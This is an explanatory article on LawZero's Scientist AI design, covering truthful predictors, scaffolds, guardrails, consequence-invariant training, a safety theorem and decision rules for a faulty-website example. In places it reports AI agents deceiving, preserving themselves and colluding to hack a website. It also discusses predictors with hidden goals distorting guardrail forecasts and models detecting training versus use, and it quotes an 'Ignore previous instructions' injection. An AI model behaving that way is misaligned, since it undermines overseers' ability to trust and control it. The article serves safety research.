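# Building an agent around a truthful predictor: how forecasts are turned into decisions, and what limits them

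## What does it mean to build an agent around a predictor?

An agent built around a predictor is a software system that acts on forecasts from a model that only forecasts. The model, called the predictor, takes a statement such as "this patch will fix the fault" and returns the probability that it is true. Other software holds a goal, collects possible actions, queries the predictor about the effects of each, picks one and carries it out. AI safety researchers are interested in this design because the choice happens in ordinary code, which people can read and change, rather than inside a neural network, whose workings are mostly opaque.

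The most developed proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation. It builds on older work on question-answering "oracles", decision rules, and scoring rules, which grade forecasters so that honest probabilities score best. The Scientist AI is still a design. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes the work as under way with much left to do, and the technical papers mostly consist of requirements, arguments and proofs.

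### A statement goes in, a probability comes out

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs a probability of 0.05. A query usually also includes context, meaning facts to take as given, and Q(y | x) denotes the probability that the predictor Q assigns to statement y in context x. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines Q as stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query. The statement must be something that can be true or false, such as "Yoshua prefers red to other colours", which rules out "Hello!" and "Red is the best colour".

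A chatbot can look similar from the outside, since it can also answer a question with a percentage. But it runs on a large language model, which starts out by learning to continue text, so the model's probabilities are for which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. After "The Earth is", the model estimates how likely a writer is to continue with "round" or "flat". Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if somebody flooded the internet with pages declaring the Earth flat, a model that learned from those pages would output the same claim, and each further page would make the error harder to correct. When a chatbot writes "about 5%", that too is text of the kind a person might write at that point.

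Developers then train the language model further to make it an assistant that people like. From that stage on, its answers depend partly on how people will receive them. LawZero attributes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to this dependence.

The Scientist AI's predictor has a different target, the Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior P₀, a spread of belief over possible ways the world might work, and updates it on a dataset Dₙ by the rules of probability. The ideal answer to a query is whatever probability results:

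Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when its only target is this number, so that its answer depends on the prior, the data and the form of the model, and never on the answer's possible effects. An honest predictor, also called truthful, can still be wrong. If its data are misleading, or it has too little computing power to work out what they imply, it can return 0.05 for something that is bound to happen. LawZero's two main methods for producing truthful predictors are contextualization, which rewrites training text to distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true", and consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of the predictor's answers.

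### Agency comes in degrees

Whether the assembled system counts as an agent, and whether the predictor inside it does, depends on what agency means. In classical decision theory, a rational agent behaves as though it had beliefs and preferences, and chooses actions that further its interests. Fornasiere and colleagues start from this definition and break agency into three properties, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

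Systems differ in their affordances, the range of actions open to them. A weighing scale can only display weights. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Systems also differ in intelligence, which covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from what they know.

Goal-directedness is the hardest of these properties to define. The proposal is that a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by favouring one of two outcomes that are otherwise on a par. A chess engine, for example, favours winning over losing. A classifier that only learns to fit its data has no preference in this sense, but giving one of its classes double weight introduces one. By that standard, a spam filter that counts each missed spam message twice is already slightly goal-directed. This is consistent with treating agency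 as a matter of degree, and the filter has too few affordances for its preference to be a concern.

On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three properties: intelligence, affordances and goals. The predictor is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, very few affordances (it can output a number) and no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers they associate with loss of human control, so removing any one would remove most of the risk. They restrict both affordances and goals for redundancy.

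Of the two restrictions, the absence of goals has to support most of the safety case, because a predictor no longer has zero affordances once people read its numbers and act on them. The 2025 paper illustrates zero affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot affect the world. The same paper acknowledges that even a pure question-answering system influences the world through its users. If software acts on the predictor's numbers automatically, the predictor's influence extends as far as the software's.

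Goals are also easy to add from outside. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a language model trained only to model human text has no goals as a predictor, but that people can readily make it pursue one by writing a goal into the prompt and acting on the text it returns. The model then imitates what a person with that goal might do. Building an agent around a predictor also adds a goal from outside, but the goal is in code written for that purpose, and the predictor still estimates whether statements are true.

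### The parts, and one turn of the loop

The scaffold is the software around the predictor. It sends queries to the predictor, uses the answers and releases the output, such as a reply to a user or a command to a machine. Bengio and colleagues define a scaffold broadly as any procedure that calls the predictor and other tools to produce outputs. They call the scaffold and predictor together the "system".

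An invented example will make the other parts concrete. A company's website has developed a fault, an automated system has the job of fixing it, and a patch is ready. There are four things the system could do, and for each of them the predictor supplies the chance that the fault gets fixed and the chance that the site suffers an outage:

| Option | Chance of a fix | Chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
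| Deploy to all servers now | 95% | 8% |
| Staged rollout, a few servers at a time | 90% | 1% |
| Ask an engineer | 70% | 0.4% |
| Do nothing | 5% | 0.5% |

Doing nothing carries a slightly higher risk of an outage than asking an engineer, because an unattended fault can bring the site down by itself.

The loop begins when an operator gives the scaffold a goal, here "fix the fault". The forecasts are useful only if somebody turns this goal into a statement that is definitely true or false, such as "the error rate is back to normal within two hours". Somebody also has to specify the harm event, the outcome whose probability the system monitors, which in this case is an outage.

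Next, a proposer generates candidate actions. It might be a fixed list, a search program or a language model, and it need not be trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow a scaffold to consult an untrusted agentic model for this. Fornasiere and colleagues make a similar split inside the Scientist AI itself, between a generator, which may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, and a neutral estimator that evaluates them. They compare this to proof systems in theoretical computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover. However, a predictor is only approximate, while a proof-checker is exact. An untrustworthy proposer can leave out good options. Whether it can do worse than that depends on how accurate the forecasts remain for plans chosen because they look good.

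Writers draw these lines in different places. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper from outside the project, has the scaffold itself do the planning and proposing. Keeping the proposer separate makes clear which component has to be trustworthy and which does not.

The scaffold queries the predictor twice for each candidate, once about the fix and once about the outage, which yields the eight numbers in the table. A decision rule then picks one option. A crude rule that takes the option with the highest chance of a fix would choose immediate deployment to all servers, at 95%.

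Before taking an action, the scaffold runs it through the guardrail, which blocks the action if the forecast probability of harm is too high. In the Scientist AI, the guardrail consists of a predictor that estimates the risks of candidate outputs and a threshold that people set. If the company tolerates at most a 2% chance of an outage, the guardrail blocks immediate deployment, which has a forecast of 8%. The scaffold then tries the staged rollout, which passes with a forecast of 1%. If every option had failed, the scaffold would have abstained, withholding the action and falling back on a safe default that the designers chose in advance. It is not obvious what the safe default should be here, because even doing nothing carries a 0.5% chance of an outage. A scaffold can also abstain from answering a question by declining to release a probability.

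The scaffold then starts the rollout and records what happens, for example that errors fell on the first ten servers. Because the predictor keeps no memory, the scaffold stores this record and adds it to the context x of the next round's queries. The record is not used in the predictor's current training. Bengio and colleagues allow such observations to be added to a larger dataset for a later, fresh training run, as ordinary records of what happened, but they rule out using them to reward or select the current predictor.

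In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described this loop, which feeds outputs and new observations back into the next query, as the way to convert a Scientist AI into an agent. They said they wanted to avoid it, at least for non-agentic uses. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the overall system may be agentic even if the predictor is not, and calls for the agency to be implemented in explicit code that people can audit.

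### Observing an action and taking it

The queries in the loop need one piece of notation from the study of cause and effect. To evaluate deploying to all servers, the scaffold needs a prediction of what would happen if it did so. This can be very different from what usually happens when someone is seen to have deployed to all servers.

Suppose the company's faults come in two kinds, mild and severe, and 12% are severe. Deploying a patch to all servers at once causes an outage in 5% of mild cases and 30% of severe ones. Engineers know this is risky and mostly keep it for emergencies, so of all the full deployments in the company's records, 80% took place during severe faults. Someone who reads in the log that an engineer deployed to all servers, and knows nothing else, should put the chance of an outage at

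P(outage | deployed to all) = 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 5% = 25%.

The automated system is in a different situation. It does not know which kind of fault it faces, and its own decision to deploy does nothing to make the fault severe. The proportions that matter are those among all faults:

P(outage | do(deploy to all)) = 0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 5% = 8%.

In the second line, do(a) means that the system intervenes by choosing action a itself, which cuts the link between the action and whatever normally prompts it. All the table's figures, including the 8%, are for interventions. A scaffold that used the 25% instead would be treating its own choice as evidence about the fault. Here the mistake would make it too cautious, but the same mistake can just as easily make a scaffold not cautious enough. For example, if engineers deployed to all servers only when they knew the fault was trivial, the records would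 make deploying to all servers look safer than it is.

The example also shows that, in general, an intervention does not change beliefs about the past. Learning that an engineer deployed to all servers raises the probability that the fault was severe from 12% to 80%. Deploying to all servers oneself leaves that probability at 12% and changes only the forecast of what happens next. Bengio and colleagues make this a training requirement. Adding a do() clause to a query may change the predictor's probabilities for future events but must not change those for past events. They apply this in particular to the predictor's own released answers, which are also acts with effects. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that, for those answers, the distinction between observing and intervening matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its reports.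 If a hypothetical report simply arrives from outside, both give the same result. Similarly, if the company had decided on full deployments by tossing a coin, the log entry would not be evidence about the fault, and both calculations would give 8%.

Training a network to make this distinction is a separate problem. The 2026 paper suggests training the predictor on many statements in do() form, generated from small causal models. Fornasiere and colleagues list accurately evaluating "what if the answer were q?" questions as an open problem.

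### From the boxed oracle to a predictor without goals

The idea of getting safety from a machine that only answers questions is older than the Scientist AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) is the standard treatment of such a machine, which it calls an Oracle AI. Armstrong and his colleagues saw no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence is a ceiling, and they worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed. They considered an oracle that was already superintelligent and kept in a box, analysed and criticised various methods of controlling it, and found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. The oracle's answers are themselves a channel to the outside, so an oracle with a goal can pursue it through the people who read them. The goal need not be sinister.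 For example, an oracle that cared about the long-run accuracy of its predictions would have a reason to make the world more predictable (Bengio et al., 2025).

That paper, published in February 2025, keeps the question-answering format and acknowledges its resemblance to the earlier oracles, but shifts the effort from containment to training. The plan is to build a machine with no persistent goals, which learns by adjusting its parameters to explain a fixed body of data and gets no feedback about what its answers did in the world. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes the approach as to "train the AI within the box", so that preferences are very unlikely to develop. The guardrail still checks the outputs, but if it relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, it is only as reliable as those estimates, and a predictor with a hidden goal could distort them. The 2025 plan requires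 showing that training leaves no goals behind, whereas the hard part in 2012 was building a box that would hold a superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on how agency might still emerge.

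## How is the predictor meant to be kept truthful and free of goals?

Current AI models can pick up goals that nobody chose. In the September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate text written by people with goals of their own, and they pick up those goals along with the patterns in the text. They then go through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. Some of the reward depends on human approval, which encourages sycophancy and deception. Staying in operation is also a useful step towards almost any goal, so a model can end up acting to preserve itself even though no one trained it to.

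In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues change both stages of training for the Scientist AI's predictor. They label the text differently, train the predictor toward a different target, and remove any reward that depends on the effects of its answers.

### Separating facts from claims

In the first step, contextualization, software sorts the raw data into two kinds of record, each with its own syntax. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has been run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said or wrote something, along with the venue and date.

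"The Earth orbits the Sun" can enter the dataset as a fact. The Flat Earth Society's claim that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²" enters as a record that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. The dataset does not label the claim itself true or false, but the predictor should give it a probability near zero because it conflicts with most of the other data.

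When there is doubt, the sorter classifies a record as a communication act, even if it comes from a respectable source. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that used the earlier name "truthification", Bengio (2025) put claims in scientific papers in the same category as tweets.

The two syntaxes let someone ask either what a person would write in a given context, which gets roughly what a language model would produce, or whether a statement is true. Bengio noted in the talk that a scaffold could still build an agent by asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal. But the people writing the scaffold would then know that they were asking for agency. The syntax should also weaken attacks that hide instructions in a web page, because "Ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words, and the predictor isn't trained to obey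 such records. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker might corrupt the sorting software or a large part of the dataset.

The paper gives no finished algorithm for the sorting. This is a significant gap because a Bayesian update treats its data as certain, so if the sorter labels a false claim as a fact, the predictor will treat it as certainly true. The paper recommends checking data quality and abstaining more often to allow for such errors, which are expected to be rare.

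### The truth of a claim as a hidden variable

Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the training data will be communication acts (records of what someone said). A predictor trained on them might get plenty of practice at modelling what people say about medicine or politics but very little at judging whether it is true.

The recipe treats the truth of each claim as a latent variable, a quantity that the data do not show directly but that helps explain them. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted x, training must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must assign that explanation a probability.

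Here is an invented example. Before seeing any reports, a predictor gives a 50% chance that a certain compound dissolves in water. A laboratory then reports that it does. The laboratory would write this 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so

P(true | laboratory's report) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%.

Now suppose the report came from a company selling the compound, which would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The same calculation gives about a 51% probability that the claim is true. The wording is identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the information about the source. A thousand copies of the company's advertisement would add almost nothing if they all came from one marketing campaign.

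Bengio and colleagues expect factual variables to play a large part in the explanations that fit the data best, because one fact can explain many utterances. For example, the fact that the compound dissolves would explain the laboratory's report, a translated safety sheet and a student's complaint about a ruined experiment. An explanation based only on habits of speech has to account for each of these separately, which makes it longer, and the prior favours shorter descriptions. The paper lists this expectation as an assumption that developers would have to check on a real system.

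The meaning of "x is true" is the part I̶ would be hardest to check.

For most claims, no record labels the hidden variable directly, so the network could come to use it to represent something close to truth instead of truth itself, such as "well-informed people would agree that x". When an audience member asked Bengio in 2025 which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this kind of drift in meaning. He had arguments that it would not happen but could not completely rule it out.

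The 2026 paper argues that a wrong reading would also have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and would need a longer description to do so. This argument is strong against arbitrary misreadings but weaker against the reading "well-informed people would agree", which is short and fits nearly everything people have written. Only measurements that overturned informed opinion would distinguish that reading from the correct one. The paper's proposed tests include questions from fields where factual records are rare and pairs of queries that differ only in their syntax.

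### One target for training

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, written J. The recipe requires that the Bayesian posterior Pₙ be the only predictor with a loss of zero:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

Any departure from the posterior therefore costs something, whether it comes from flattery, strategy or carelessness.

The paper sets conditions for J but does not settle on a formula. No computer could calculate the posterior exactly for questions this broad, because it would have to weigh every possible causal model of the world. A trained predictor can only approximate it.

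Confident errors matter most for safety. With a tolerance of 0.1, the paper counts an answer as a confident error if it is above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of queries met in use that produce such errors shrinks to zero as training continues. This follows almost directly from their assumption that gaps of any fixed size between predictor and posterior become vanishingly rare, because every confident error involves a gap of more than five percentage points. The result concerns the share of queries, so a predictor could satisfy it and still be badly overconfident on a few unusual ones.

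### The Explainer

A network that answers in a single pass can miss considerations that slower reasoning would reveal. The recipe therefore adds a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements relevant to a query. The predictor then scores those statements.

In the website fault example from the previous section, the question is whether deploying the patch to all servers would cause an outage. The Explainer might propose the statement "the fault is severe". The predictor scores this statement and forecasts the chance of an outage with and without it. The system then averages the forecasts over many sampled cases and gets the same 8% as before. For a mathematical conjecture, the intermediate statements might be the steps of a proof sketch.

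People can read these statements to get some idea of how the system reached an answer. The statements are also used in training. If the stated probabilities imply an 8% chance of an outage but the final answer is 1%, the inconsistency raises the loss. Training should therefore penalize explanations that merely sound good. However, if the Explainer leaves out the consideration that matters, the system again relies on the network's quick estimate.

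### Training without feedback from consequences

Requiring accurate predictions can create a reason to influence the outcomes being predicted. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who wants to predict Brazil's results. He can predict a loss and then deliberately play badly to make it happen.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. Its central rule is that training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have once people use them. The rule covers predicted or hoped-for effects as well as actual ones.

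Developers therefore can't train the predictor by reinforcement learning on outcomes in the world. They also can't choose between versions of it by how often their live forecasts come true, although this looks like ordinary quality control. Suppose the company with the faulty website saves two versions of its predictor, called checkpoints, tries both on live faults and keeps the one whose forecasts came true more often. If engineers acted on the forecasts, that checkpoint's forecasts may have come true more often partly because they influenced what the engineers did. The company has to choose between the checkpoints by their fit to the fixed dataset instead.

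The predictor may still forecast consequences. It can learn from past records what tends to follow a full deployment, and it can answer questions about the effects of its own answers. Training may correct an 8% forecast because the posterior is 6%, but it must not penalise the predictor because an outage followed the company's use of the forecast.

One way to satisfy the rule is to split the loss into two parts. One part shapes beliefs about the past and how the world works, using only the dataset. The other trains forecasts that follow from those beliefs. A "stop-gradient" between them prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the beliefs. Without it, a network might reduce its loss by shifting its beliefs toward ones that made the future easier to predict.

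The paper also defines consequence invariance formally, as a symmetry. The definition involves swapping two future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails on a coin nobody has tossed yet, while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor exactly as it treats that predictor's counterpart under the swap. A reward for heads would break this symmetry. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has the symmetry, because it is determined by the prior and the data, and the swap changes neither.

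They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where the released forecasts can shift the odds of each step. To steer the marker towards +5, the forecasts would have to push it right when it stood at 0. Left and right are mirror images in this setup, so a consequence-invariant predictor cannot favour either direction at 0 and therefore cannot steer the marker towards +5. Steering towards 0 is still possible, because 0 is its own mirror image.

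So the symmetry only rules out a goal if some swap exchanges it for an equally likely alternative. The protection also depends on whether queries can describe that alternative, which the paper calls a critical caveat but does not analyse. It would be hard to say what alternative "people can no longer switch the system off" would be swapped with. It is also an open question how the plain rule about training signals relates to the formal symmetry, and outsiders would find the symmetry hard to test.

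### The safety theorem

Even if no training signal favours harm, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Training starts from a random network and involves further randomness, so the result is one of a very large range of possible predictors. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that the result is dangerous.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail, rather than abstaining on every query, would raise the risk of the harm event by more than a limit people have set. The guardrail relies on the predictor's forecasts, so a dangerous predictor would usually have to underestimate harm often enough to let damaging outputs through.

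The theorem groups predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same loss. This makes the comparison fairer. Most random networks are harmless because they output nonsense, which reveals little about the accurate ones that training produces. Two quantities then enter the bound:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the networks are still random.
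- C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one in a million predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could multiply that fraction by at most 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

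The proof is short. Write A for the set of dangerous predictors, B for a loss band, ν₀ for the probabilities before training and νₜ for those after t steps. The total probability of danger is a weighted average over the bands:

νₜ(A) = Σ νₜ(A | B) νₜ(B).

By the definitions of the two quantities, each band satisfies

νₜ(A | B) ≤ C_bad × ν₀(A | B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The weights νₜ(B) add up to 1, so the average obeys the same limit.

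Everything then depends on the two numbers being small. To suggest why R_shell might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where the harm event is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Causing it might take 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. Suppose that 1% of the predictors in a loss band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

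0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The 1% figure is only illustrative. The theorem does not assume independence, so R_shell is the actual fraction of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors. Bengio used a similar calculation for the board game Go in a 2025 talk. If one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200.

### How much does the bound establish?

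Independence is a poor assumption here, because the same network weights produce all the judgments. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has learned the mistaken rule that users who keep returning to a chatbot must be benefiting from it. That rule could corrupt all 10,000 judgments, and the dangerous fraction would then be about one in a thousand rather than 10^−20,000.

An appendix to the paper replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's deviation from the posterior as a direction in a space with roughly as many dimensions as there are possible queries. If only 10,000 of a billion dimensions matter for a particular harm, they account on average for one part in 100,000 of the squared deviation. If all directions are about equally common, predictors whose deviation is concentrated in those dimensions would be exponentially rare.

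Shared biases put that condition in doubt. According to the appendix, the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes that barely affect the loss and that many predictors have in common. The mistaken rule about returning users could be one if few training queries involved it. The recipe requires training to give substantial weight to queries about harm, which should expose some of these biases, but how many is an empirical question.

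The theorem assumes a cap on C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues say openly that the rest is algebra once a reader grants it. The theorem only requires C_bad to be finite, but a large value can make the bound useless. In the one-in-a-million example, a C_bad of a billion would bound a probability at 1,000. They expect a small value because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. This is a good argument that training involves no deliberate search for such predictors. It is harder to rule out that training makes them more likely by accident, since it favours rules that are easy to learn and fit most of the data, and some of those rules may also underestimate harm.

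According to the paper, neither quantity in the formula can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to estimate because it concerns random networks that happen to be as accurate as trained ones, and random initialisation would almost never produce such a network. The paper suggests training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would show much less, because a thousand training runs would probably turn up nothing whether the true rate were one in a million or one in 100,000.

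The definition of danger also narrows the result, because it measures risk by the posterior's forecasts. If the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, a predictor that also fails to forecast it counts as safe. The argument from rarity, in turn, applies only to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones. In one of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. A single wrong release might be enough to cause harm in that case, and the paper excludes isolated honest mistakes from its scope.

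Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who reject the premise about C_bad. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the predictor behind its guardrail approaches the posterior behind the same guardrail. If the guarded posterior is safe over a whole deployment, the system is safe in the limit. This result needs no assumption about enrichment, but it gives no bound for a predictor after finite training, and all training is finite. Nor does the guarded posterior's safety over a whole deployment follow from each output passing the guardrail, since many small risks can add up.

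### Knowledge that a model does not report

A model's internal states may contain information that never appears in its answers. The problem of getting the model to report this information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and collaborators. Suppose the network's internal states encode that a staged rollout will corrupt a database in a way no engineer would notice. In the training examples, people knew the right answers, so "report what is true" and "report what an engineer would conclude" fit those examples equally well. The two rules give different answers only in cases like this one, where the engineer would be wrong.

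Contextualization helps by giving the engineer's opinion its own syntax, separate from "x is true". The remaining difficulty is whether "x is true" has kept its intended meaning. Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning as a possible obstacle.

In the talk, Bengio proposed what he called an incomplete solution. He treats the predictor as a classifier with three answers: "true" for probabilities near 1, "false" for those near 0 and "unknown" for those in between. He argued that, with enough data and computing power, the worst outcome is that the predictor answers "unknown" about something it could have deduced. People could then trust its "true" and "false" answers, and a guardrail could treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

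Future harms need an extra step, because the statement "there will be an outage next week" is not yet definitely true or false. The statement "the posterior probability of an outage is below 2%" is already true or false, since the prior and the data fix that probability. A guardrail can use the predictor's forecast to check this second statement if it leaves a margin for error. If the forecast is never more than half a percentage point away from the posterior, any forecast below 1.5% guarantees a posterior below 2%. The staged rollout, at 1%, would pass. Setting the margin requires knowing the size of the error, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring it to future work.

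Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that this method would miss knowledge that the network cannot put into words. The worst case is a goal-directed process hidden in the weights that produces sensible explanations while distorting the forecasts that matter for safety. They argue that such a process must either appear in the Explainer's statements or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem makes unlikely. Their reply on ELK therefore depends partly on C_bad and R_shell, whose values are uncertain.

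### What the theorem leaves out, and what LawZero has built

The theorem covers a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agentic scaffolds, and deployments in which several predictors interact, to future work. In the website example, a small bound would make it unlikely that the predictor systematically hides the risk of an outage, but it would not show that the decision rule is sensible or that the whole loop is safe. LawZero's press release for the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee.

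LawZero has not published any experiments on contextualized training. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed three works, and the only experiment among them used existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi, Kitts and their colleagues disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models as the models processed a chosen sentence, either by switching some activations off (dropout) or by adding random noise. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models often answered with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell dropout from noise.

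The experiment matters for safety because developers have used dropout during training. A model that can detect dropout might be able to tell whether it is being trained or used, and could in principle behave differently in each case. But the experiment does not test whether contextualized data or consequence-invariant training produces an honest predictor.

No full Scientist AI predictor exists yet. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The eventual predictor is not meant to start from a pre-trained language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that early experiments could. Researchers would train an existing model further on contextualized data with the new objective, then compare its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models.

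## How are forecasts turned into actions?

A predictor, however truthful, only forecasts what would follow from each option, and a decision rule then chooses an option. For the faulty website, the predictor forecasts a 95% chance of a fix and an 8% chance of an outage from deploying the patch to all servers, 90% and 1% from a staged rollout, 70% and 0.4% from asking an engineer, and 5% and 0.5% from doing nothing. Different decision rules can pick different options from these same forecasts.

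### Maximising the chance of success

The simplest rule takes the action with the highest forecast chance of reaching the goal:

choose the action a with the largest P(G | do(a)).

Here G is the goal statement, "the fault gets fixed". The rule deploys the patch to all servers, at 95%.

This rule requires only one query per action, and it works even if the probabilities are badly wrong, as long as their order is right. If the predictor returned 60%, 50%, 30% and 1%, the system would still deploy to all servers.

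The rule depends on the preferences of whoever wrote G, and anything left out of G has no effect on the choice. Outages are not part of G, so the rule would select an action with any risk of an outage if it made a fix slightly more likely. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme case: an AI with the goal of making deadly diseases less common could achieve it by eliminating all life. The goal can also come from something other than a person. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), they got it from another AI agent.

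### Putting a price on each outcome

A scaffold can instead weigh several outcomes against each other. People assign each outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and the rule picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes.

This is the rational agent of decision theory split between two places. The predictor supplies the beliefs and people supply the preferences.

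Suppose the company counts a fix as worth 1 and an outage as costing c. Each option then scores P(fix | do(a)) − c × P(outage | do(a)):

| Option | c = 0.5 | c = 10 | c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to all servers | 0.91 | 0.15 | −3.05 |
| Staged rollout | 0.895 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Ask an engineer | 0.698 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Do nothing | 0.0475 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

If an outage costs half as much as a fix is worth (c = 0.5), the rule selects deployment to all servers. It selects the staged rollout when c is 10 and asking an engineer when c is 50. The company does not need to know c exactly, because the rule selects the staged rollout for any value between about 0.71 and 33.

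The size of the forecasts now matters as well as their order. At c = 10, if the predictor put the staged rollout's chance of an outage at 3% instead of 1%, the rollout's score would fall to 0.60 and asking an engineer would score higher. The calculation also assumes that an outage is equally bad whether or not the fault gets fixed. If it isn't, the scaffold needs a forecast for each combination of outage or no outage and fixed or not fixed.

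The preferences are those of whoever assigns values to the outcomes, and anyone who can read the code can see them. But an outcome that nobody thought to value counts as zero. Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a foolproof description of unacceptable behaviour could require an exponentially long list.

### Ruling out risky actions first

A third approach avoids pricing harm against success. The scaffold discards every action whose forecast harm is above a limit τ, then maximises the chance of success among the rest:

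choose the action a with the largest P(G | do(a)), subject to P(H | do(a)) ≤ τ,

where H is the harm event. With a limit of 2% on outages, the rule picks the staged rollout. At 0.45% it would ask an engineer, since that would be the only option left. Even doing nothing would fail.

Under this rule, a user can choose the goal while the company or a regulator sets the limit. Forecasts of harm need to fall on the correct side of τ, so a small error near the limit can change the decision, while a larger error far from it may not. Below the limit, the rule ignores differences in risk. An agent following it would choose an action with a 91% chance of a fix and a 1.9% chance of an outage over the staged rollout, although most people would probably not accept almost twice the risk for one more percentage point of success.

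*AI Safety* adds a category between allowing and withholding an action, for actions that need further checks or a person's approval. If the company let the system act alone when the forecast risk was below 2% and required approval between 2% and 10%, the system could still propose deploying to all servers, but an engineer would have to agree.

### Choosing at random, in proportion to a score

All the rules so far take the single best option. A scaffold can also choose at random and give better options a higher chance. If S is a safety condition, here "no outage", the probability of choosing action a is

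π(a) = P(G and S | do(a)) / Σ P(G and S | do(b)), where the sum runs over all candidates b.

The predictor has to forecast the combination of G and S, because separate forecasts for the two do not determine it. If fixes and outages were independent for each option, the website example would give:

| Option | Fix and no outage | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy to all servers | 87.4% | 35% |
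| Staged rollout | 89.1% | 35% |
| Ask an engineer | 69.7% | 28% |
| Do nothing | 5.0% | 2% |

The system would deploy to all servers about a third of the time, because an 8% chance of an outage lowers that option's score by only 8%. Averaged over its random choices, it would fix the fault 85% of the time and cause an outage 3.3% of the time. Always choosing the staged rollout would fix the fault more often and cause fewer outages.

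Making the rule less random helps only a little. If the scaffold raised each score to the tenth power before working out the proportions, it would still deploy to all servers 43% of the time. Applying the 2% limit first works better because it rules out full deployment. The scaffold would then choose the staged rollout 54% of the time, ask an engineer 43% of the time and do nothing 3% of the time.

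An agent might choose with some randomness because the option with the highest forecast may rank first because of a forecasting error, and a rule that always takes the maximum will always take that option. Bengio and colleagues use proportional sampling for a related purpose in the 2025 paper. They want a neural network to sample scientific theories in proportion to how plausible each is and how well it fits the data, so that it keeps considering several good theories. One method they suggest is the GFlowNet, a type of network that learns to sample in proportion to a score.

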